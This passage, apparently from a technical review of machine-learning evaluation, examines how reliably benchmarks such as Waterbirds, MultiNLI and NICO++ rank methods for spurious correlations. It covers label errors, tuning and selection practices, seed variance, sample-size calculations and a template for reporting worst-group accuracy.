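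The "agreement" of 0.41 for Waterbirds is therefore a slope, not a correlation with other benchmarks. Some of it may also come from Citybirds, a copy of Waterbirds that Bell and colleagues made with urban and rural backgrounds, since such a similar dataset with the same $K$ is likely to agree with the original.

ImageNetBG, which tests whether models rely on image backgrounds, fails all three requirements. ERM does about equally well on all its groups, and the methods' scores are close together.

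### The case against MultiNLI

MultiNLI meets the first two requirements but not the third. Its $K$ is −0.15, so the reweighted model did slightly worse than ERM on the worst group, and the negation words are probably not what makes that group hard. The slope is −0.04, so MultiNLI agreed no better with similar benchmarks than with dissimilar ones. Bell and colleagues conclude that it is unsuitable for comparing methods for handling spurious correlations, which they attribute to its use for a purpose its creators did not intend.

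The slope is weak evidence for this. $K$ depends on the network, and Bell and colleagues say in a footnote that values from ResNet and BERT cannot be compared. They leave CivilComments out of a later experiment for that reason. CivilComments is the only other BERT benchmark in the study, so nearly every point on MultiNLI's line compares BERT with ResNet. Bell and colleagues also give a single learning rate, 0.001, for the models used to compute $K$. This is 100 times SubpopBench's default for BERT, and they did not include MultiNLI when they checked other learning rates.

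The requirement is also debatable, because every benchmark would fail it if one method were best for every kind of spurious correlation. Benchmarks would then agree however much their $K$ differed, so all the slopes would be flat.

The low $K$ is a better reason for caution. Group DRO's lead on MultiNLI is among the most reproducible results in this field, and Group DRO came first again, with 75.6 percent, when Bell and colleagues reran the methods. But a reproducible result on MultiNLI may not predict which method will cope best with a strong spurious correlation. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* makes a similar argument about tests on data unlike the training data. According to the paper, ERM often comes first on these tests because many of them don't include the harmful shifts in spurious correlations they are supposed to test.

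### Noise also lowers agreement

Random error in the scores makes benchmarks seem to disagree more than they do. Let $\rho_A$ and $\rho_B$ be the shares of the variance between methods that reflect real differences on benchmarks A and B. If the errors are independent, then roughly

$$r_{\text{observed}} \approx r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{\rho_A\,\rho_B}.$$

If real differences made up 60 percent of the variance in scores on each benchmark, two benchmarks that agreed perfectly on those differences would show a correlation of only 0.6.

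Bell and colleagues do not correct for this, and they give no confidence intervals for the correlations or slopes. They do rule out the explanation that scores on one benchmark are too close together to rank, since the standard deviation across methods is 6.2 points on Waterbirds and 5.8 on NICO++. But noise also increases these standard deviations, so a noisy benchmark can appear to separate methods well.

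Worst-group accuracy on NICO++ is especially noisy because Yang and colleagues set aside only 50 test images per group, which gives a binomial standard deviation of about 6.9 points at 38 percent accuracy. Some of this error cancels when methods are compared, since all are tested on the same images, but the ranking is still unreliable. CRT, which retrains the last layer with balanced sampling, had the highest worst-group accuracy, at 43.3 percent. A variant that uses weights instead of sampling had the lowest, at 23.3 percent, although the two methods' average accuracies were 85.2 and 85.0 percent.

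Disagreement between benchmarks can be usefully compared with disagreement between two studies of the same benchmark. Bell and colleagues retrained the methods with SubpopBench's code and search procedure. Their study and SubpopBench share eight benchmarks, and the table compares the winning methods on seven of them, leaving out CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays.

| Benchmark | Best method, Yang and colleagues | Best method, Bell and colleagues |
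|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | DFR, 91.0 | LISA, 87.0 |
| CelebA | DFR, 90.4 | DFR, 87.8 |
| CivilComments | LISA, 73.7 | Group DRO, 72.5 |
| MultiNLI | Group DRO, 76.0 | Group DRO, 75.6 |
| MetaShift | MMD, 85.9 | Balanced sampling, 80.0 |
| ImageNetBG | Mixup, 82.4 | CRT, 78.2 |
| NICO++ | CRT, 43.3 | Focal loss, 37.8 |

LISA and Mixup both train on blends of examples, and focal loss gives less weight to examples that the model already classifies well. The best method changed on five of these seven benchmarks. Focal loss had tied for 15th of 19 on NICO++ in the earlier study. One known difference is that Yang and colleagues selected these models on the test set, while Bell and colleagues used validation data. Even so, if the best method on NICO++ changes this much between two studies with the same code, the disagreement between NICO++ and Waterbirds is weak evidence of how the two benchmarks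 differ.

### Choosing a method by the nearest benchmark

Bell and colleagues suggest that someone with a new dataset should calculate its $K$, find the benchmark with the closest value and use the method that did best there. They tested this on eight datasets, treating each in turn as new. They report that the chosen method gave the best result on five, but one of those is a tie.

Choosing by $K$ raised worst-group accuracy by about 0.3 points on average compared with always using group DRO, the best method on average over all the benchmarks. It did 0.5 points worse than always using balanced sampling, the best method on average over the benchmarks they considered valid. Most of that loss came from MetaShift, where using the closest benchmark led to choosing LISA, which scored 72.3 percent against 80.0 for balanced sampling.

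Results are more consistent on which methods are safe choices. Group DRO, CRT, balanced sampling and balanced loss weights all had high, fairly stable scores across the benchmarks.

### Mislabeled birds

Waterbirds also contains wrong labels. Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022) appear to have been the first to report them, in *MaskTune*. They found that some landbirds were labeled "waterbird", which they attribute to similar species names. They also found that some background photographs already contained birds, so an image labeled "landbird" could also show a waterbird. They corrected the labels and removed the images with extra birds by hand, but don't report how many images either change affected.

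*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) identifies the mislabeled species as the western wood-pewee, the eastern towhee and the western meadowlark. A text search for "tern" probably caused the error, because all three names contain those letters and terns are on the list of waterbirds.

They don't say how many images this affects. The dataset has 11,788 images of 200 species, or about 59 per species, so roughly 180 images probably have the wrong label. The test set should have about 87 of them, half on land backgrounds, and that half is about 7 percent of the 642 test images labeled as waterbirds on land. A model that recognized every bird correctly would therefore score about 93 percent on this group. A model can score higher by learning the wrong labels, since the same species are mislabeled in the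 training set.

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues report that ERM's worst-group accuracy rose from 60 percent to 80.8 ± 1.3 percent after their corrections. This greatly overstates the likely effect of the corrections, because they took the 60 percent figure from Sagawa and colleagues instead of rerunning ERM on the original data. Better tuning alone can explain the increase, since Joshi and colleagues got 80.1 percent with ERM and Youbi Idrissi and colleagues got 85.5 percent, without reporting any corrections.

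Jo and colleagues provide better evidence, although they tested only two methods on the corrected labels: group DRO and their own extension of it. The extension is also designed to handle changes within each group, by training on slightly altered internal features. With the corrected labels, its worst-group accuracy rose from 90.8 to 95.1 percent. Group DRO's rose from 90.6 to 94.1 percent, though the 90.6 figure appears to come from an earlier paper. The extension's lead therefore grew from 0.2 to 1.0 points, but these results don't show whether the ranking of other methods would change.

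### A different mix of species

Jo and colleagues also changed which waterbirds appear on land. They kept only waterfowl, such as mallards and grebes, in that group's training images, and only seabirds, such as gulls and puffins, in its test images. They corrected the labels in this version too.

| Method | Original | Corrected labels | Corrected labels, shifted species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jo and colleagues' method | 90.8 ± 0.2 | 95.1 ± 0.4 | 93.7 ± 0.2 |
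| Group DRO | 90.6 ± 0.2 | 94.1 ± 0.6 | 91.7 ± 0.3 |
| Progressive data expansion | 90.3 ± 0.3 | – | 84.4 ± 4.6 |
| DFR, refitted on training data | 90.2 ± 0.8 | – | 89.2 ± 1.5 |
| LISA | 89.2 ± 0.6 | – | 79.1 ± 1.8 |

The five methods were within 1.6 points of each other on the original dataset but up to 14.6 points apart after the shift, and DFR overtook progressive data expansion. Methods that nearly tie on the standard test can therefore differ widely in how they handle unfamiliar members of the same group. Some of the decline may be due to having less training data, since removing the seabirds probably left fewer than the usual 56 training images of waterbirds on land.

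A similar change to CelebA had a larger effect. When none of the blond men in the training set wore glasses and all of those in the test set did, the worst-group accuracy of progressive data expansion fell from 91.0 to 56.3 percent. However, the test group must be very small, because most of the 180 blond men in the original test set don't wear glasses.

### Several datasets under one name

Group DRO appears to gain 1.1 points, from 90.6 to 91.7 percent, when the species shift, although the shift should make the task harder. Jo and colleagues traced the apparent gain to errors in the labels. Group DRO loses 2.4 points when the baseline is its result on the corrected dataset without the shift.

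Readers can easily miss such a change because the versions share a name. In *Masktune*, the code repository for the MaskTune method, aliasgharkhani tells users to download the corrected images and put them in a folder called "Waterbirds". The dataset-hosting site Hugging Face has a copy that is also called Waterbirds but is based on the original release, and the description of that copy doesn't mention the label errors.

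"Corrected Waterbirds" can refer to two versions of the dataset. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues relabeled species and removed images, while Jo and colleagues describe only the relabeling. Group DRO scored 89.3 ± 3.1 percent in the first study and 94.1 ± 0.6 percent in the second. The difference could come from the removed images, the tuning or chance.

Someone who reran group DRO on the original labels and got 90.6 percent would seem to have failed to reproduce the 94.1 percent result, because the gap is almost six times that result's reported spread. A new method could also gain about four points over its baselines from the labels alone if researchers test it on corrected labels but copy the baselines from papers that used the original ones.

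## Practices that make comparisons more trustworthy

Most of the errors described so far have a known remedy, but each remedy addresses only one or two of them. For example, rerunning group DRO on corrected Waterbirds labels prevents gains from the label correction from being credited to a new method, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty in accuracy measured on a CelebA test group of only 180 images.

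| Practice | Error it removes | Cost | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun baselines in the same code | Differences in data version, starting network and scoring | Training every baseline again | Poor tuning of unfamiliar methods |
| Give every method equal tuning trials, ERM included | Gains that come only from more tuning | Trials for each method | Uneven coverage when some methods have more settings |
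| State the selection rule and every use of group labels | Unnoticed differences in information | A sentence and a table column | The differences themselves |
| Retrain with fresh seeds after tuning | Luck in the winning run | A few runs per method | Luck in the choice of settings |
| Vary the backbone and data split as well as the last layer | Spreads that are too small because most choices were fixed | Full retraining | Flaws that every split shares, such as wrong labels |
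| Name the type of every error bar | Confusion between kinds of uncertainty | Almost nothing | Sources of error that nobody measured |
| Report all group accuracies and all failed runs | Changes hidden by the minimum, and averages over successful runs only | A longer table | Noise in small groups |
| Release per-example predictions and dataset versions | Unpaired comparisons and unnoticed changes in data | A small file | Mistakes made during training |

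### Same code, equal tuning

Copying baseline results from earlier papers is still common. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) uses results from the original papers "whenever available" and gives fair comparison as the reason. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) reruns baselines only on two datasets where published figures are missing, and gives them the same tuning budget as its own method.

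Even the choice of scoring program can change a result. In *Shortcut Learning in a Public Grape Disease Dataset* (2026), the same trained detector scored 0.845 with one program and 0.836 with another. That gap is about as large as the differences between methods that the study examined.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) shows that tuning all methods equally can strengthen a baseline. The study covers domain generalization, where a model trains on several sources of data, such as photographs and cartoons, and is tested on a new one. Each of nine algorithms, including ERM, received 20 random tuning trials. ERM beat the best published average on all four datasets where that comparison was made, and no other algorithm beat ERM's average over seven datasets by more than one point. Part of ERM's improvement came from a larger network and stronger image augmentation,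 which a baseline copied from earlier papers would have lacked.

Giving each method the same number of tuning trials does not guarantee equally good settings. Delzer and Bender found that small changes to the settings of one correction method drastically changed its accuracy, even between two versions of the same dataset. Group DRO had fewer settings to search and gave more consistent results. Researchers can reduce this problem by including each method's published settings among the trials and widening any search range whose best value lies at its edge.

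### Stating the selection rule

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that an algorithm is incomplete without a rule for choosing its hyperparameters. They also ask researchers to disclose and limit any selection on test data. When they selected on test data themselves, they allowed each algorithm 20 evaluations on data from the test domain and did not use early stopping.

Results on digits with misleading colors show why disclosure matters. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) aims to learn features that support the same classifier in every data source.

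| Selection data | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out data from the training sources | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Data from the test source | 58.5 | 70.2 |

Comparing IRM's 70.2 with ERM's 52.0 would show a gain of 18.2 points, but 6.5 of those points come from giving only IRM the better selection data.

Worst-group studies can use group labels for training, for refitting the last layer, or for selection. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* sorts its baselines by whether they use group labels in training, in validation, or not at all. This is clearer than most tables, but it puts JTT and DFR in the same tier, although JTT only chooses settings with the validation labels and DFR trains on them. A separate column for each use would show the difference. Park and colleagues state that they select every method's checkpoint with group labels, even for methods that do not train on them.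 They put methods that do not use the labels throughout in a separate comparison.

### Fresh seeds, networks and splits

The winner of a hyperparameter search often has a lucky seed as well as a good setting. Unlike luck with the validation images, a lucky seed also raises the test score, because the network itself has learned better. Suppose a researcher tries 16 equally good settings once each, and scores vary across seeds with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The best of 16 runs is on average about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's test score could be up to 2.6 points too high.

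Yang and colleagues reran the winning settings with new seeds, because a setting can win through a lucky seed. A method can also win if its search happens to try good settings, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated their whole study three times, with new settings, initial weights and data splits.

*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) measured how much each random choice affects results on five tasks, changing one source of variation at a time and training 200 models for each. Resampling the data caused the most variance. Changing the initial weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as changing the data order. Repeating the hyperparameter search with everything else fixed caused, on average, about as much variance as changing the initial weights. The study did not measure worst-group accuracy, so the proportions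 may differ on spurious-correlation benchmarks.

Resampling data by drawing training sets with replacement and testing on the examples left out needs changes for spurious-correlation benchmarks. On Waterbirds, this would leave only about 35 distinct training images of waterbirds on land instead of 56, which makes the task harder. It would be better to pool all 831 images of waterbirds on land and divide them again into 56 for training, 133 for validation and 642 for testing, then do the same for the other groups. On CelebA, all photographs of one person should stay in the same part. Scores on new splits are not comparable with published ones, so researchers should also report scores on the official split.

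Varying the pretrained network takes little compute for text models because Sellam and colleagues released 25 pretrained BERT networks, each of which took about four and a half days to train on 16 specialized chips. Other researchers can download several and only need to fine-tune them. For methods such as DFR, each run should also retrain the layers below the last one.

A study can vary every source of randomness and still be repeatable. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) derives all its randomness from one master seed, which a program splits into a separate seed for each run and each source of variation. Others can then repeat the experiment, and two methods can share the same random choices where that makes sense.

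### Error bars, failures and files

Papers should state whether the number after a plus-or-minus sign is a standard deviation or a standard error, and how many runs it is based on. Yang and colleagues report standard deviations over three seeds, while Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report standard errors over three repetitions. A reported ±0.5 therefore corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.5 in the first paper and about 0.9 in the second.

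The number of runs matters too. In the grape study, adding two seeds to the first three raised the standard deviation of one score from 0.0030 to 0.0245.

Researchers should report every group's accuracy and size alongside the worst-group accuracy, so that readers can calculate the average under either convention and catch swapped columns. They should also count failed runs in the main result, or at least show the result with and without them. Octadion and colleagues, for example, repeated their analysis with the excluded runs restored.

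Releasing per-example predictions lets later researchers run paired tests. Recording whether a model was right on each of the 5,794 Waterbirds test images takes only about 7 kilobytes for ten runs. Marchenko and Somov released their predictions, labels, group identifiers and split indices with a named version of their code, so others can repeat every analysis without querying a language model again.

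### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose two methods have the same seed standard deviation $\sigma$ and a researcher wants to detect a true difference $\delta$. With $n$ runs each, the difference between their means has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. A result is significant at the 5 percent level when the measured difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To have an 80 percent chance of this, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger. Solving for $n$ gives

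$$n = 2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2 \approx 15.7\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2.$$

For a spread of 1.5 points, the numbers per method are:

| True difference | Runs by the formula | Runs for a t-test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 36 | 37 |
| 2 points | 9 | 10 |
| 3 points | 4 | 6 |

The formula is slightly optimistic for few runs because it treats the standard deviation as known. With four runs each, the chance of detecting a 3-point difference is about 65 percent rather than 80 percent.

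When the spreads differ, the formula becomes $n = 7.85\,(\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2)/\delta^2$. In the rerun by Youbi Idrissi and colleagues, group subsampling and group DRO differed by 2.0 points on Waterbirds, with spreads of 1.1 and 3.4 over five runs each. The formula gives about 25 runs of each method for that gap. Methods with smaller spreads need far fewer runs. If two methods both had the 0.62-point spread that Wang and colleagues found over ten seeds, seven runs each would be enough to detect a one-point gap.

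The weak point of the calculation is its estimate of $\sigma$. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, a tutorial on reinforcement learning, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) give an example in which a pilot of five runs underestimates $\sigma$ by 40 percent, which can easily happen. The calculation then gives 7 runs when 17 are needed. They recommend at least 20 pilot runs and more final runs than the formula gives. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests about ten pilot runs, which is more realistic for large networks but leaves $\sigma$ more uncertain.

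*Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) found no significant difference in one environment when it compared methods using five seeds. A simulation based on those seeds showed that five runs would detect a 1.5-fold difference only 33 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for ten runs and 84 percent for fifteen. With fifteen runs, the new method beat every baseline by a statistically significant margin. The study used a rank test, which cannot reach the 5 percent level with three runs per method, however large the difference.

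Bouthillier and colleagues recommend estimating how often method A would beat method B when one run of each is compared. They suggest a threshold of 75 percent, with 29 runs of each method to keep the risk of missing a real improvement at 5 percent. If scores are normally distributed with equal standard deviations, 75 percent corresponds to a difference in means of about 0.95 standard deviations, or 1.4 points when the standard deviation is 1.5 points.

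### Resampling runs and test examples together

More runs reduce only the uncertainty from training. A two-level bootstrap also includes the uncertainty from having few test images. Sellam and colleagues call their version the Multi-Bootstrap. For worst-group accuracy, it would work like this:

1. Draw as many runs as there are, with replacement. If the two methods share seeds or starting networks, draw the same pairs for both. Otherwise, draw their runs separately.
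2. Draw test examples with replacement within each group, and use the same ones for every run of both methods.
3. Calculate each run's worst-group accuracy on those examples, average over the runs, and subtract one method's average from the other's.
4. Repeat a few thousand times and take the middle 95 percent of the differences.

When the baseline is only a published number, researchers have no baseline results to resample. Sellam and colleagues advise calculating an interval for the new method and showing where the published number falls relative to it, without claiming anything about how much the baseline varies.

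The Multi-Bootstrap has two weaknesses when applied to worst-group accuracy. First, it underestimates variation when there are few runs. With three runs, one resample in nine consists of a single run repeated three times, and the standard deviation of the resampled averages is about 18 percent too small. Colas and colleagues found that an ordinary bootstrap over five runs gave false positives about 10 percent of the time instead of 5, and they advise against using it with fewer than 20. Second, the method's proof covers scores that are averages over examples. Worst-group accuracy is a minimum over groups, which behaves differently when groups are nearly tied, so researchers should also report a confidence interval for one group chosen in advance.

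*When Stillness Looks Fake* (2026), a study of deepfake detectors, uses a simpler formula that suits small numbers of runs:

$$\text{SE}^2 = V_{\text{test}} + \frac{s_A^2}{n} + \frac{s_B^2}{n}.$$

$V_{\text{test}}$ is the variance of the difference when only the test data are resampled, and $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the two seed standard deviations. The study then widens the interval because three runs give only a rough estimate of each standard deviation. This adjustment is small when most of the uncertainty comes from the test data and grows as the seeds contribute more.

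### Seven checks for a worst-group gain

Marchenko and Somov propose seven checks for prompts that seem to improve worst-group accuracy. Six need only saved predictions, and most also work for trained classifiers with small changes.

| Check | What to report | Use for trained classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Metrics without groups | Worst-class and balanced accuracy on the whole test set | Applies directly |
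| Random groups | The same comparison after dividing examples at random | Applies if random groups keep the real group sizes |
| Selection baseline | The best gain beside the gain expected from chance | Applies when researchers pick a winner by test score, but must include seed variation |
| Group stability | How often the same group comes last in resampled data | Applies, across seeds as well |
| Number of groups | Results and interval widths for other groupings | Useful on CivilComments, less so where four groups define the problem |
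| Initially worst group | The gain on the baseline's worst group | Applies, with the group chosen on validation data |
| Model transfer | The gain with another language model | Needs retraining with another backbone |

The selection baseline needs the most care. It must count every variant researchers scored on the test set, including unreported ones, and be computed from the candidates' own predictions. Marchenko and Somov found that optimized prompts disagreed with the starting prompt about twice as often as simple edits did, so a limit based on the edits was too low. Similarly, a baseline built from small changes to ERM would probably understate the noise for a method that changes many predictions.

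Repeating a comparison with another backbone costs less than $2.50 per benchmark for prompts, but it is expensive for classifiers because each new backbone needs new tuning. This check tests whether a gain carries over to other backbones, so a gain that disappears can still be real for the original one.

### When compute is short

These practices require many more training runs, and many researchers don't have the compute for them. Repeating a 16-trial search ten times takes 160 runs per method, while searching once and rerunning the best configuration ten times takes 26.

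Bouthillier and colleagues studied what the cheaper design gives up. If $V$ is the variance of one run and $\rho$ is the correlation between runs that share the same fixed choices, the average of $k$ runs has variance

$$\frac{V}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho V.$$

The second term does not shrink to zero as $k$ grows. Varying more choices lowers $\rho$, so it can make the average more accurate even if individual runs differ more. In their experiments, 100 reruns that varied only the initial weights were at best as precise as two complete repetitions. Reruns that varied everything except the hyperparameter search were as precise as 2 to 100 complete repetitions, depending on the task, and took 21 hours, compared with 1,070 for the complete repetitions. The result still depends on luck in the single search, but researchers who already rerun their best configuration can vary the other choices without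 extra compute.

Other savings also give something up:

- **Fewer baselines.** Rerunning only ERM and the closest rival supports claims about those two. Copied scores for other methods can provide background, but not a ranking.
- **Paired runs.** Two methods can share splits, starting networks and data orders. If their paired scores have a correlation of 0.5, this halves the number of runs needed. It saves nothing if the methods respond differently to the same choices.
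- **A frozen network.** Refitting last layers takes little compute, but the results apply only to that network.
- **Larger targets.** Five runs can be enough for a large difference, but they rarely support a claim of one point.

*When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025) proposes a test for small gains that uses only about three paired differences. A plain bootstrap would be unreliable with only three, because its interval excludes zero whenever all three differences have the same sign. If the two methods are equally good, this happens a quarter of the time.

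*CRAX* (2026), a reinforcement-learning benchmark, reports that running more than five seeds helps little on most tasks, though it uses ten for its main results. Averaged over its tasks, the 95 percent interval was about ±90 percent of the mean with two seeds, ±40 percent with three and ±22 percent with five.

A single run of each method is too little to support almost any claim. In simulations by Bouthillier and colleagues, single-run comparisons missed about 75 percent of meaningful improvements and produced false positives about 10 percent of the time.

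### A worked case

Suppose a new method scores 91.8 ± 0.3 on Waterbirds over three seeds. The paper reports this as an improvement over group DRO, whose score of 91.4 it copies from Sagawa and colleagues.

If 0.3 is a standard deviation, the 95 percent interval for the new method's mean is

$$91.8 \pm 4.30 \times \frac{0.3}{\sqrt{3}} = 91.8 \pm 0.7.$$

This interval includes 91.4, the copied group DRO score, so the lead would not be significant even if that score were exact. The copied score comes from one selected model and has a binomial standard deviation of 1.1 points, and the new score has about the same uncertainty from the test images. Without per-example predictions, the best available option is to treat the two errors as independent, which gives the difference a standard error of about 1.6 points. The interval for the difference runs from about −2.7 to 3.5 points and does not account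 for group DRO's seed variation.

The paper can report that its method came close to the published group DRO score and that its three runs agreed, but these results don't show whether one method is better or the two are equally good. If the new method needs fewer group labels, a similar score could still make it useful.

For a more conclusive comparison, the researchers should run ERM, group DRO and the new method on the same version of the labels, with equal hyperparameter searches and the same selection rule. The group DRO search should include the adjustment for small groups, since the copied group DRO result used it. They should then retrain each method's selected configuration with about ten new seeds.

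Suppose these runs give seed standard deviations of 0.6 for the new method and 1.5 for group DRO. Detecting a true difference of 1 point would take 21 runs of each. Giving the noisier method more runs reduces the total number of runs, since 25 of group DRO and 10 of the new method would give the same precision. Detecting a difference of 0.4 points would take about 130 runs of each.

Even then, the result would apply only to these test images. A lead of 0.4 points amounts to fewer than three of the 642 test images of waterbirds on land. If the two models disagree on 10 percent of such images, confirming that the lead holds for new ones would take about 49,000 new photographs of waterbirds on land. Reruns can therefore show whether the new method is at least a point better on this test set, but Waterbirds is too small to show whether a 0.4-point lead would hold for new images.

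If the rerun scores are about equal, the paper should report a tie. If group DRO scores well below the published 91.4, the researchers should first check that their code reproduces that result with the published settings.

### A reporting template

The entries below are invented examples for the same case.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Data | Waterbirds, original labels, official split, file checksum |
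| Scores | Minimum over four groups, with the average weighted by training shares |
| Group labels | New method: selection only. Group DRO: training and selection |
| Starting network | ResNet-50, named ImageNet weights |
| Tuning | 16 trials per method, ERM included, with search ranges and published settings listed |
| Selection rule | Best worst-group validation accuracy over all trials and epochs |
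| Final runs | 10 fresh seeds for the new method, 25 for group DRO, whole network retrained |
| What varied | Data order and new-layer weights varied; split and pretrained weights fixed |
| Error bars | Seed standard deviation, dividing by $n-1$ |
| Failed runs | One group DRO run below 80 percent, included in the mean |
| Group results | Mean, spread and number of test images for all four groups |
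| Comparison | Difference with a 95 percent interval over runs and test images |
| Candidates | Number of methods and variants scored on the test set |
| Copied figures | Source, number of runs and type of error bar, marked in the table |
| Files | Code version, settings, and predictions for every run and test image |
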